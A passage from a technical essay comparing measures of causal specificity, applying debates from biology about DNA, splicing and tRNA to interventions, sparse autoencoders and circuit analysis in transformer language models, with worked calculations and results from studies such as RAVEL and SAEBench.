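These figures do not quite measure SAD, however, because Griffiths and colleagues lacked data on how common each variant is and treated all variants as equally common. Neves, Zucker and colleagues (2004), in *Stochastic yet biased expression of multiple Dscam splice variants by individual cells*, had already found that different types of light-sensing cell make broad but distinctive ranges of variants. *Assessing long-distance RNA sequence connectivity via RNA-templated DNA–DNA ligation* describes transcript abundance as spanning many orders of magnitude. The 15.2 bits are therefore an upper limit. The result also depends on the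 population chosen. A single neuron makes only 10 to 50 variants, so splicing within one neuron has at most 3.3 to 5.6 bits.

The choice of effect also changes the answer. Flies engineered to make only 4,752 variants still grow normal neuronal branches, so 3 of the 15.2 bits make no difference to that growth. Flies with 1,152 variants have branching defects.

### Biologically normal interventions

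Weber rejects SAD because its values depend so heavily on the population. The objection to INF is that it lets in too much. Cells use transfer RNAs, or tRNAs, to match each three-letter piece of messenger RNA to an amino acid. Somebody who could swap a cell's tRNAs after every step of protein assembly could make almost any protein from any messenger RNA of the right length. Physics does not forbid this, so under INF tRNA is about as specific as DNA. Weber calls such scenarios "mad" and counts only biologically normal interventions, which have to meet two conditions:

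1. The change could also result from natural processes, such as mutation, with a non-negligible probability.
2. The change is compatible with the normal functioning of the rest of the organism.

Replacing all of a cell's tRNAs would garble its other proteins, so it fails the second condition. Replacing only the few molecules about to be used would spare the other proteins, but no natural process does that. Alternative splicing meets both conditions, so DNA counts as more causally specific than splicing only if its measured specificity is higher.

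For a protein of 333 amino acids, which is about average, there are 20³³³ possible sequences, or about 1,439 bits. Most of them will never arise, so Weber restricts the comparison to sequences that differ from the original by two substitutions:

log₂ (333 × 332 / 2 × 20²) ≈ 24.4 bits

This is well above the 15.2 bits for splicing. Weber also argues that altered splicing enzymes would not add to the 15.2 bits, because the gene is unlikely to contain a second set of cutting signals for them to recognise, so they would fail to splice it.

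Weber has not simply assumed the conclusion, because the conditions don't mention DNA and they exclude tRNA for reasons unrelated to counting states. But the result depends on choices that the conditions leave open, such as the number of mutations. A single substitution in the same protein gives 333 × 19 = 6,327 variants, far fewer than splicing gives. DSCAM is about 6,000 bases long, enough for about 2,000 amino acids, so one substitution there gives about 38,000 variants, almost exactly as many as splicing.

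The probabilities matter even more. The figure of 24.4 bits treats all the double mutants as equally likely, although Weber criticises Griffiths and colleagues for treating splice variants that way. Suppose that one cell in a hundred has a double mutation and the rest have the original sequence. The DNA then has

h(0.01) + 0.01 × 24.4 ≈ 0.32 bits

where h is the binary entropy. For DNA to reach 15.2 bits, about 58% of the cells would have to be double mutants. Weber's conditions say which states are relevant but not how often to use them, and with realistic frequencies splicing would usually win.

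In *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes* (2017), Weber counts states without weighting them by probability. Weber also calls biological normality "a difficult concept" and tries to replace it with degrees of possibility. A state is more possible if reaching it takes fewer or less demanding changes. A double mutant takes two changes to the DNA, while making the same protein by swapping tRNAs takes at least four, because the experimenter has to restore the original tRNAs after each substitution. The ranking depends on how changes are measured, which could be by steps, energy or effects on fitness.

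Weber argues that the comparison should be limited to normal interventions because biologists want to explain how organisms stay alive and reproduce, and accepts that this brings biological function into causal explanation. tRNAs have the function of keeping the genetic code constant, whereas genes have no function of keeping their sequences constant. This difference is real, but it is close to the distinction between machinery and instructions that specificity was supposed to justify.

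*How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* argues that philosophers have to agree on the relevant kind of variation, and apply it to every candidate, before they can use measurements to settle the dispute. That seems right. Weber has shown that DNA has a larger range than splicing when the question is which proteins a lineage could make after a few mutations, but splicing explains why two neurons in the same fly have different DSCAM proteins.

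### The same choice in a transformer

If any intervention is allowed, INF is even less useful for transformers than for cells. An experimenter can replace the output of any MLP block in GPT-2 small with any vector. Later layers rescale their input before using it, which limits how much they can add, so a large enough vector will dominate the final sum. By choosing the vector's direction, the experimenter can make the model output almost any of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. All 12 MLP blocks therefore have an INF close to the maximum of 15.6 bits, including any that do nothing of interest in normal use. INF doesn't distinguish between these blocks, just as it doesn't distinguish between tRNA and DNA when interventions are unrestricted.

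To apply SAD, an experimenter would save a head's activations on a large sample of text and set the head to each value as often as it occurs there. Ablation with values from other inputs comes close to this. Zero ablation uses a value that the head may never produce, and mean ablation can do the same. For example, if a head represents "Anna" and "Boris" by opposite vectors, their average is near zero and represents neither. Steering, which adds a multiple of some direction to the activations, can move them much further from their normal values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite experiments that multiplied features by up to 15.

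### Activations the model never produces

Grant and colleagues prove that even patching with natural values can create an unnatural activation. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r), both of which are on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, some activation will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods shifted activations away from the natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a transformation of the activations to find directions that carry a chosen variable.

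Such a shift may be harmless. If later layers respond only to the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 9 makes no difference to them, even if it never reaches 9 on natural inputs. In other cases the shift activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They built a small network in which inputs of class A activate one of two units, and a third unit stays off for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs made the network answer "A", as expected, but only because it turned on the third unit. An experimenter who saw only the answer would attribute it to the wrong mechanism. The added vector's measured specificity, in bits, would then include control that it never has in normal use.

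In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure these stayed silent on all the test prompts. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

Distance from natural activations at the point of intervention, the obvious warning sign, failed to identify successes that depended on a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change in activations was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger one.

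Their alternative is to limit each later neuron, after the intervention, to the range it covers in natural runs with the same answer, excluding the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The score was at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of activations was unusual, the score on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

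Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially prone to this problem. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mostly from those pathways. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. However, the same test detected no more than 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range, so it can't rule out unusual combinations of in-range activity.

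### The strength of an intervention

A comparison between two features also depends on how strongly the experimenter activates each one. Suppose feature A selects among five answers as its activation goes from 0 to 10, its natural range, and any higher value produces the same nonsense. Feature B has the same natural range but does nothing until its activation reaches 50, where it switches the output to French. Over the natural range, A has up to 2.3 bits of causal specificity and B has none. If the experimenter instead sets each feature to 40 half the time and 60 the other half, A has none and B has 1 bit.

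Using the same strength for both features does not guarantee a fair comparison, because there are several ways to define "the same". In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with fixed groups of features. They took pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, patched the features' contribution from one sentence into the other, and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". They did this once with the activation levels the autoencoder had assigned and once with levels refitted by another method. They then rescaled the refitted patch to match the original, either in the length of the added vector or in how much it changed the model's next-token probabilities.

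The original patch switched a Llama model's answer on 175 of 304 new inputs. When the refitted patch was matched to the original for length, it failed to switch 11 of these answers and switched 1 other. When it was matched for its effect on the output instead, it reproduced every decision, and the average gap between the two patches' effects fell from 0.181 to 0.021 logits. But on 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token position gave a smaller average gap than output matching, 0.012 against 0.047.

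Matching the output also uses the model's response to set the strength of the intervention. Zhang and colleagues therefore use it to diagnose the disagreements that remain, and don't take agreement with the original patch as proof that either is faithful to the model. Measuring specificity this way would partly equalise the quantity being compared.

### Normal interventions on a trained network

Weber's conditions suggest allowing a wider range of values than those found in one sample of text, but not arbitrary vectors. Applying the conditions to transformers is an extrapolation, since Weber wrote about cells and the interpretability researchers discussed here don't refer to biology when they frame the problem. A normal intervention would give a component a value it could take on some realistic input, and would leave the rest of the network working as usual. Liu and Chen's limits on later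 neurons are the closest existing test of the second requirement.

Interventions that are both natural and isolated are harder to find in neural networks than in biology. A point mutation occurs naturally and can change one gene while leaving the rest of the genome alone. In a trained transformer with fixed weights, activations ordinarily change because the input changes, and a new prompt changes many components at once. A new prompt therefore violates Woodward's requirement that an intervention on a component not affect the output by other routes. Patching one head meets that requirement but can create a combination of activations that no prompt would produce. Choosing prompts that differ in a single word keeps this loss of naturalness small.

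"Realistic input" also brings back the dependence on a population that Weber wanted to avoid. Liu and Chen estimated their natural ranges from the same templated prompts on which they intervened, and note that a separate sample would be a stricter reference. An activation that never occurs in those prompts might be common in Python code. A model also has no obvious counterpart to an organism's survival. Its error on ordinary text could serve as one, but someone would have to decide how large an increase counts as damage.

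Experimenters have to decide which interventions count before they see the results. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) distinguish an intervention in a causal model from the real action that is supposed to carry it out. For do(C=c) on a head's output, the two match exactly. If C is "the subject is plural", the experimenter has to decide which activations count as setting it. If the experimenter accepts only patches that make the network write "are" and dismisses the rest as abnormal, the hypothesis that C controls the verb cannot fail. Jørgensen and colleagues prove more generally that if an action counts as an intervention only when its results fit the causal model's own definition of that intervention, every causal model that fits the observational data passes every test.

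The right set of interventions also depends on the claim being tested. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm done by unnatural activations depends on the claim too. To explain why a model answered "Paris", an experimenter should stay close to activations that occur when the model answers similar questions. An engineer who plans to steer a model by setting a feature to ten times its usual strength needs to know what happens at that strength, even though the feature would never reach it without intervention.

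## Specificity as one cause for one effect

An engineer who turns up a feature to make a model write French may find that the answers also become shorter and ruder. The feature could have many bits of control over the choice of language and still be a poor tool, because bits measure only how much a cause influences one effect. Woodward's second sense of specificity concerns the cause's other effects.

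Under Woodward's definition, as given in *Specificity of association in epidemiology* (Blanchard, 2022), the relation between X and Y is one-to-one specific to the extent that, within a specified range of variables, X is the only cause of Y and Y is the only effect of X. The relation between smoking and lung cancer is not fully specific in either direction, because asbestos also causes lung cancer and smoking also causes heart disease.

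Epidemiologists have argued about one-to-one specificity for decades. In 1965 Bradford Hill listed it among the signs that a correlation is causal, using the example of nickel refiners, who had high rates of lung and nose cancer but not of other serious diseases. Blanchard recounts that Berkson had relied on a similar idea in 1958, when he wrongly doubted that smoking causes lung cancer because smoking was also associated with so many other diseases. A cause can have many effects, so one-to-one specificity helps to rank causes but does not determine whether something is a cause. An attention head that influences twenty behaviours may be a cause of all twenty.

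### Pairing states and counting effects

Woodward's definition counts variables, but philosophers also apply the idea of one cause for one effect to the states of a single pair of variables. Here, a relation is one-to-one if each state of the cause produces exactly one state of the effect, and no two states of the cause produce the same one. An attention head that carries one of four names, and makes the model write whichever name it carries, meets this standard. The same head might also change the tense of every verb in the sentence, in which case it would have more than one effect.

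The two readings are easy to confuse. *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* (Bourrat, 2021) illustrates the pairing of states with an enzyme that binds to only one substrate and another that binds to several and so speeds up more reactions. This example fits the one-cause-one-effect reading at least as well, since the second enzyme has more effects.

Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, defends the move from variables to states by arguing that several variables can often be merged into one, with the original variables becoming its states. But merging does not remove the difference between variables and states. Suppose the four-name head also sets the language of the answer, so that Anna always comes with English, Boris with Russian, Carla with Italian and David with Welsh. If the experimenter merges name and language into one effect variable, the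 head's four states still match four distinct effects one to one, but the unwanted change of language no longer appears as a separate effect.

### Variation of information

The measure that Bourrat proposes in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* applies to the pairing of states. It adds two kinds of leftover uncertainty:

VI(E; do C) = H(E | do C) + H(do C | E)

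The first term is the uncertainty about the effect that remains once the experimenter has set the cause. The second is the uncertainty about which setting the experimenter chose when only the effect is known. Both are zero when the pairing is perfect, so a lower value means a relation closer to one-to-one.

The four small mappings used earlier to illustrate range of influence show what each term adds. C again has four equally frequent states.

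| What the states of C do | H(E given do C) | H(do C given E) | Variation of information | Divided by joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each produces its own effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two produce one effect, two produce another | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Each produces one of its own two effects, at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| All produce the same effect | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first and third mappings both have a range of influence of 2 bits, but they differ in variation of information because the effect in the third depends partly on chance.

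The last column corrects for size. If a head carries 1,024 names and the model confuses them in pairs, the variation of information is 1 bit, the same as in the second row, although the head has 9 bits of control. Bourrat therefore divides by the joint entropy H(E, do C), the total uncertainty about cause and effect together, which gives 0.5 for the second row and 0.1 for the head with 1,024 names. The result ranges from 0 for a perfect pairing to 1 for no relation.

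Calcott, in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, points out that subtracting this normalised value from 1 leaves a familiar quantity. The joint entropy consists of the mutual information plus the variation of information, so

1 − VI / H(E, do C) = I(E; do C) / H(E, do C)

One-to-one specificity in this sense is the range of influence divided by the total uncertainty involved. In *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity*, Bourrat accepts that the new form is more elegant but compares the difference to calling a glass half full instead of half empty.

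An experimenter who has measured a head's range of influence already has most of the data needed to calculate the variation of information. The head from the earlier example gives the name it carries a probability of 0.85 and each of the three others 0.05. It has about 1.15 bits of control out of a possible 2. The two conditional entropies are about 0.85 bits each, so the variation of information is 1.7 bits, or 0.60 after normalisation.

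The choice of states matters even more here than it did for range of influence. Suppose the experimenter treats 1,000 saved activations as separate states, and each of four names reliably results from 250 of them. Someone who sees the name still can't tell which of the 250 activations produced it, so log₂ 250, or about 8 bits, of uncertainty remain. The normalised value is 0.80, close to the value for no relation, even though the head controls the name perfectly. Grouping the activations by name reduces the value to 0.

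### The dial and the gate again

In the earlier model of an attention head, a gate that is open with probability p lets through one of four equally likely tokens. As before, setting the content, or dial, leaves h(p) bits of uncertainty about the output. Seeing the output reveals the content only when the gate is open, so on average 2(1−p) bits about the content remain. For the gate, the first term is 2p, and the second is zero because the output always shows whether the gate was open. This gives

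VI(Y; do D) = h(p) + 2(1−p)

VI(Y; do G) = 2p

| Probability that the gate is open | VI for the content | VI for the gate | Normalised, content | Normalised, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.80 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The content has a wider range of influence than the gate when the gate is open more than half the time, but it is the more one-to-one cause only when the gate is open more than about 63% of the time. Between 50% and about 63%, the two measures rank the gate and the content in opposite orders of specificity. Without normalisation, the second threshold would be about 72%.

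### Instructive and permissive causes

Bourrat developed this comparison to settle a dispute with Calcott about embryos. A permissive cause, such as Spemann and Mangold's transplanted cells, triggers a process whose details come from elsewhere, while an instructive cause supplies those details.

Calcott explains the distinction with an imaginary device called a Waddington box. A ball dropped into one of two slots at the top of a board bounces off pins into one of four buckets. The slot and the arrangement of the pins both affect where the ball lands. In one arrangement, the left slot always leads to the second bucket and the right slot to the third. In another, the left slot leads to the first or second bucket with equal probability, and the right slot to the third or fourth. The slot has 1 bit of specificity in both arrangements, but it fully determines the bucket only in the first.

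Calcott calls a cause precise when setting it leaves no uncertainty about the effect, so that H(E | do C) is zero. In Calcott's example, a ball enters through one of two slots and passes pins on its way to one of four buckets. The choice of slot can determine the bucket only if the pins restrict the ball to two of the four, so the slot's precision has to be explained by the pins. On Calcott's account, the slot is then a permissive cause and the pins are the instructive one. The pins have fine control over which bucket each slot leads to, rather than over the final bucket itself.

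A language model could have the same structure. Suppose a prompt instructs the model to answer in French if the question mentions money and in German otherwise. A feature that represents money would then switch the output between the two languages, and with a different instruction it would switch between verse and prose. The feature is permissive in Calcott's sense, and the attention heads that carry the instruction are instructive. An experimenter who patched only the money feature would find that it reliably changes the language and might wrongly conclude that it contains information about French.

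Bourrat rightly objects that precision is only half of one-to-one specificity, which Woodward had already described. The other half is whether different states of the cause lead to different effects. Bourrat also argues that range of influence and one-to-one specificity together distinguish permissive from instructive causes, so Calcott's hierarchical analysis is unnecessary for this purpose. An instructive cause scores higher than its rivals on both measures, and a permissive cause scores lower.

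On a radio with 16 stations that is on half the time, the dial has 2 bits of control and a normalised variation of information of 0.60, where lower values mean a more one-to-one relation. The switch has 1 bit and 0.67, so the dial counts as instructive and the switch as permissive. With eight stations, the dial still has more bits but is slightly less one-to-one than the switch (0.625 against 0.60). This order reverses at about 9.4 stations, and Bourrat accepts that the distinction between instructive and permissive causes loses its appeal for a smaller dial.

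The attention head raises a harder problem for this proposal. When the gate is open 10% of the time, it has a wider range of influence than the content and a more one-to-one relation to the output, so Bourrat's rule would classify the gate as instructive and the content as permissive. When the gate is open 90% of the time, the labels swap. The hierarchical analysis is therefore still needed even with a second measure.

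Calcott replies that Bourrat has misidentified the distinction. Bourrat treats permissive causes as background conditions, like the oxygen around a match, but embryologists knew that the transplanted cells were a trigger and wanted to find out whether it was permissive or instructive. Calcott also sees no reason to combine the two measures, because DNA scores high on one and not on the other. It has an enormous range, but many different sequences produce the same protein. Bourrat answers that biologists use "permissive" in more than one way, and that most of those he quotes use it to mean a background condition.

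### Making the model place Paris in Japan

Variation of information and precision both describe one cause and one chosen effect. To find out whether a component has few other effects, an experimenter has to measure those effects separately. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of 3,552 cities, for example, the dataset includes the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. *RAVEL* tests whether a method can find a part of the model's activations that controls one of these attributes without affecting the others.

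Suppose a method claims to have found the features that represent a city's country. One intervention runs as follows:

1. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and saves the residual stream vector at the last token of "Tokyo" in one layer.
2. The experimenter runs it on a prompt that asks for the country of Paris, and stops at the same layer and at the last token of "Paris".
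3. The method translates both vectors into its own features, for instance by rotating them or by passing them through a sparse autoencoder.
4. The experimenter replaces the supposed country features of Paris with those of Tokyo, keeps the rest, translates the result back and lets the model continue. If the method is right, the model now places Paris in Japan.
5. The experimenter makes the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The model should still write "French".

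The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the other city's answer, here "Japan". The isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the model keeps its original answer, averaged over all the other attributes in the list. Huang and colleagues average the two into a disentanglement score:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolation)

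The experiments used Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023, and the reported results are from each method's best layer. One set of results is for entities that were not in the methods' training data, and the other is for prompts with new wording.

| What the method replaces | New entities, % | New wording, % |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Directions of greatest variation (principal components) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
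| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions found by an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons chosen by a trained mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions found by multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These averages overstate how well the methods work. If the model answered correctly to begin with, an intervention that changed nothing would have a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 100%, for an average of about 50%. Several of the methods did no better than that. Averaging also hides a tradeoff between the two scores. When Huang and colleagues let a method replace more dimensions, the cause score generally rose and the isolation score fell.

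Multi-task DAS did best because Huang and colleagues trained it to leave other attributes unchanged as well as to make the intended change. Ordinary DAS is trained only to produce the new answer, so its training doesn't penalize directions that also carry other attributes. Its features for every city attribute also changed the continent and the time zone. The multi-task version largely avoided this, using only 4% of the vector's dimensions for each feature.

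No method could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, though language could be separated from continent. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than from how any one method searches. Separation improved in deeper layers. For the country feature that multi-task DAS found, isolation rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16.

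A failure of isolation need not be a defect. If an intervention makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place it in Asia. RAVEL counts this as a failure because the continent should have stayed the same. But if the model works out the continent from the country, the change in continent is a consequence of the intended change in country. Woodward's conditions on interventions allow this, since they forbid only effects that bypass the target variable. The isolation score does not distinguish effects that pass through the country from effects that bypass it. To tell which had occurred, an experimenter would have to block the path from country to continent.

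### Later tests of sparse autoencoders

Huang and colleagues trained only one type of sparse autoencoder. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs, mainly on the small open models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. For RAVEL, one of their eight measures, they trained a mask to choose which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris, then measured the cause and isolation scores in the same way.

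Matryoshka autoencoders are trained so that smaller sets of features, nested inside the full set, also work on their own. They did best on RAVEL and on several other measures of how well features separate concepts, but were slightly worse at reconstructing the original activations. Researchers usually compared autoencoders by reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, and anyone who relied on that comparison would have passed over the design that isolated concepts best.

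Karvonen and colleagues also point out that changing a few important features can be enough to change the answer in RAVEL, even if many others carry the concept. A high cause score therefore doesn't show that the method has found all the features that carry it. In Woodward's terms, RAVEL tests whether the chosen features have few other effects, but not whether the effect has few other causes.

To test both, Karvonen and colleagues set features to zero instead of replacing them. If other features still carry the concept, removing the chosen ones will not remove it. In one test, targeted probe perturbation, they train a classifier for each of several classes and find the features most relevant to each. They then remove the features for one class and check whether its classifier gets worse while the others stay accurate. In the other test, they start with a classifier that has learned to rely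 on gender when it should identify a person's profession. Removing the gender features should make it better at identifying professions.

These two tests take little compute because they don't run the rest of the language model, but they therefore measure only the effect on the answer of a classifier that researchers trained on the activations. A set of features could be perfectly isolated with respect to such classifiers and still have many effects on the model's output, because the later layers may use the activations differently.

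The autoencoders can also split a concept in ways that prevent a one-to-one pairing of features with concepts. Since every pig is a mammal, an autoencoder can use one fewer active unit by learning one feature for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. Turning off the apparent "mammal" feature would leave the model's representation of pigs unchanged.

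The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues also published in 2025, used RAVEL as one test of whether methods can locate a given variable inside a model. DAS again did best overall, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. Supervision probably explains much of this, because DAS is trained on examples of the change the experimenter wants, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without information about which attributes the test will cover.

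### Which other effects count

Isolation scores depend heavily on which effects the experimenter checks, even when the component and the intervention stay the same. Suppose that replacing a city's country always changes its language and continent but never its time zone, latitude or longitude. Over RAVEL's five other attributes, the isolation score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. If the list left out language and continent, the score would be 100%. If 15 more unaffected attributes were added to the original five, such as the city's altitude and the name of its river, the score would be 90%. If the list included only attributes that follow the country, such as language, continent and currency, the score could be 0%.

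Woodward's definition counts other causes and effects only "within a specified range", so a cause's specificity depends on that range. Blanchard adds that it also depends on how one divides up the variables. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking argued that tobacco smoke contains many different substances, so it is unsurprising that it causes more than one disease. Dividing one exposure into many can turn a very unspecific cause into several more specific ones. Similarly, replacing a whole residual stream vector changes every attribute of a city, while replacing a well-chosen direction within it may change only one or two.

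Epidemiologists also consider how much a cause's effects differ from one another. Hill treated nickel as a specific cause although it led to two kinds of cancer, but thought unpasteurised milk unspecific because it could cause diseases as different as scarlet fever, tuberculosis and dysentery. Blanchard argues that Woodward's count of variables ignores these differences. RAVEL's average ignores them too. A feature that changes a city's country and language seems more isolated than one that changes its country and time zone, yet each changes one of the five attributes that should stay fixed.

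RAVEL also checks only facts about the same entity. It would not reveal that intervening on a country feature makes the model's grammar worse or affects its answers about chemistry. Karvonen and colleagues' unlearning test covers a wider range of effects. They suppress features related to biology, then check that the model gets worse at questions about dangerous biology but can still answer questions on other subjects. An experimenter could test more broadly by measuring how much an intervention changes the next-token probabilities over a large sample of ordinary text. That removes the need to list attributes by hand, but averaging could hide a rare and serious side effect.

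The appropriate list of effects to test depends on the experimenter's purpose. Somebody who wants to know how a model represents cities can reasonably compare a few attributes of cities. An engineer who plans to delete a fact from a model in use needs a much longer list, and should look at the worst score as well as the average.

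## How specific are the circuits found in language models

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating it to see whether the model needs it for a task, and by ablating everything else to see whether the circuit is enough on its own. A circuit could pass both tests even if every other task needed it just as much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore compares the circuits for six tasks in five small language models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B.

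Three of the tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in the prompt. Two more, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, are sets of school science questions. The last is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "Anna and Boris met at the shop before Anna gave the keys to" with "Boris".

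### From single examples to a task circuit

Li and Subramani built the circuit for each task in four steps:

1. They paired each prompt with a corrupted version that looks similar but has a different answer.
2. They estimated how much patching each component's activation from one version into the other would change the log-probability of the correct answer. The estimate multiplies the difference in activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the log-probability changes with the activation.
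3. They kept the top 10% of components as the circuit for that example.
4. They repeated this for 1,000 examples and kept the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

They used two scoring methods for the second step, neither of which needs a separate run for each component. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original input. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total credit for the answer as it passes back through the layers.

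The analysis also used units at two scales. The coarse units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, with 234 to 1,188 per model. The fine units were individual MLP neurons, with 229,376 to 350,208 per model.

Write S for the task circuit, Cᵢ for the circuit of example i, and D(A, S) for the drop in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, after setting everything in S to zero. The study's three measures are then

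reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

necessity = (accuracy without a matched random set − accuracy without S) / original accuracy

specificity gap for task A = D(A, S_A) − average over other tasks B of D(A, S_B)

The random set comes from outside S but matches its size and its mix of heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani measured all accuracies on 200 new prompts per task.

For a single task, the specificity gap holds the effect fixed and compares causes. It therefore approximates one half of Woodward's one-to-one specificity, that the effect has few other causes. An engineer who wants to change one behaviour cares more about the other half, that the cause has few other effects. Suppose that ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and the logic score by 50, while ablating the logic circuit lowers the logic score by 60 points and leaves addition unchanged.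 Addition then has a gap of 60, even though ablating its circuit also badly damages logic, and logic has a gap of only 10. Averaged over all tasks, comparing causes gives the same number as comparing effects, because both subtract the same set of cross-task drops. The averages that Li and Subramani report therefore reflect both halves.

### What recurs and what is specific

The coarse and fine circuits had almost opposite properties:

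| Units in the circuit | Scoring method | Median reuse, % | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4 | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are nearly the same from example to example, but ablating another task's circuit damages a task almost as much as ablating its own. Ablating a neuron circuit damages its own task far more than other tasks. However, the task circuit contains only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

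Part of the overlap between coarse circuits is mathematically unavoidable. In Gemma 2 2B, an example's circuit has 24 components, and on average between 20 and 24 of them are MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. This can't be the whole explanation, because the circuits in the Llama and Qwen models overlap much less and still have EAP-IG gaps of less than 3 points.

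Accuracy also has a floor. If ablating a task's own circuit and ablating another task's circuit both leave the model unable to answer, the two drops are equal, even if one ablation damaged the underlying probabilities more. Ablating a smaller circuit is less likely to push accuracy to this floor, and the neuron circuits are much smaller relative to the model, averaging under 1% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons per example instead of 10%, the gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points. At the coarse scale, keeping only the top 1% made the addition circuit specific in most models. Circuit size may therefore explain some of the difference between heads and neurons.

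Addition was also an exception at the usual size. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani identified the heads and MLP blocks that appear in every example's circuit for a task, then ablated those that belong to one task but not the other. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

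IOI was an exception in the other direction, because ablating its neuron circuit did not change the model's accuracy on IOI. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the study on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. Ablating the 256 features that recur across IOI examples also did no harm, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. The second ablation removed at least four times as many features, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but the conclusion makes sense for a task whose answer is a different name each time.

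Sparse features behaved much like neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, their average gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. Reuse was somewhat higher for features than for neurons (17.3% against 9.4%), mostly because of addition. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many units, which makes them easier to study, but they were far less consistent than the coarse circuits.

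The scoring method affected the coarse circuits more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one of them. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Shared machinery

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where these heads attend from the last position of the prompt. The first is an attention sink, meaning that it attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text whatever follows, with 76% of its attention on the marker and only 10% on the body of the prompt. The second puts 74% of its attention on the body, concentrating on digits in addition problems,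 truth values in logic and names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the body, where it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

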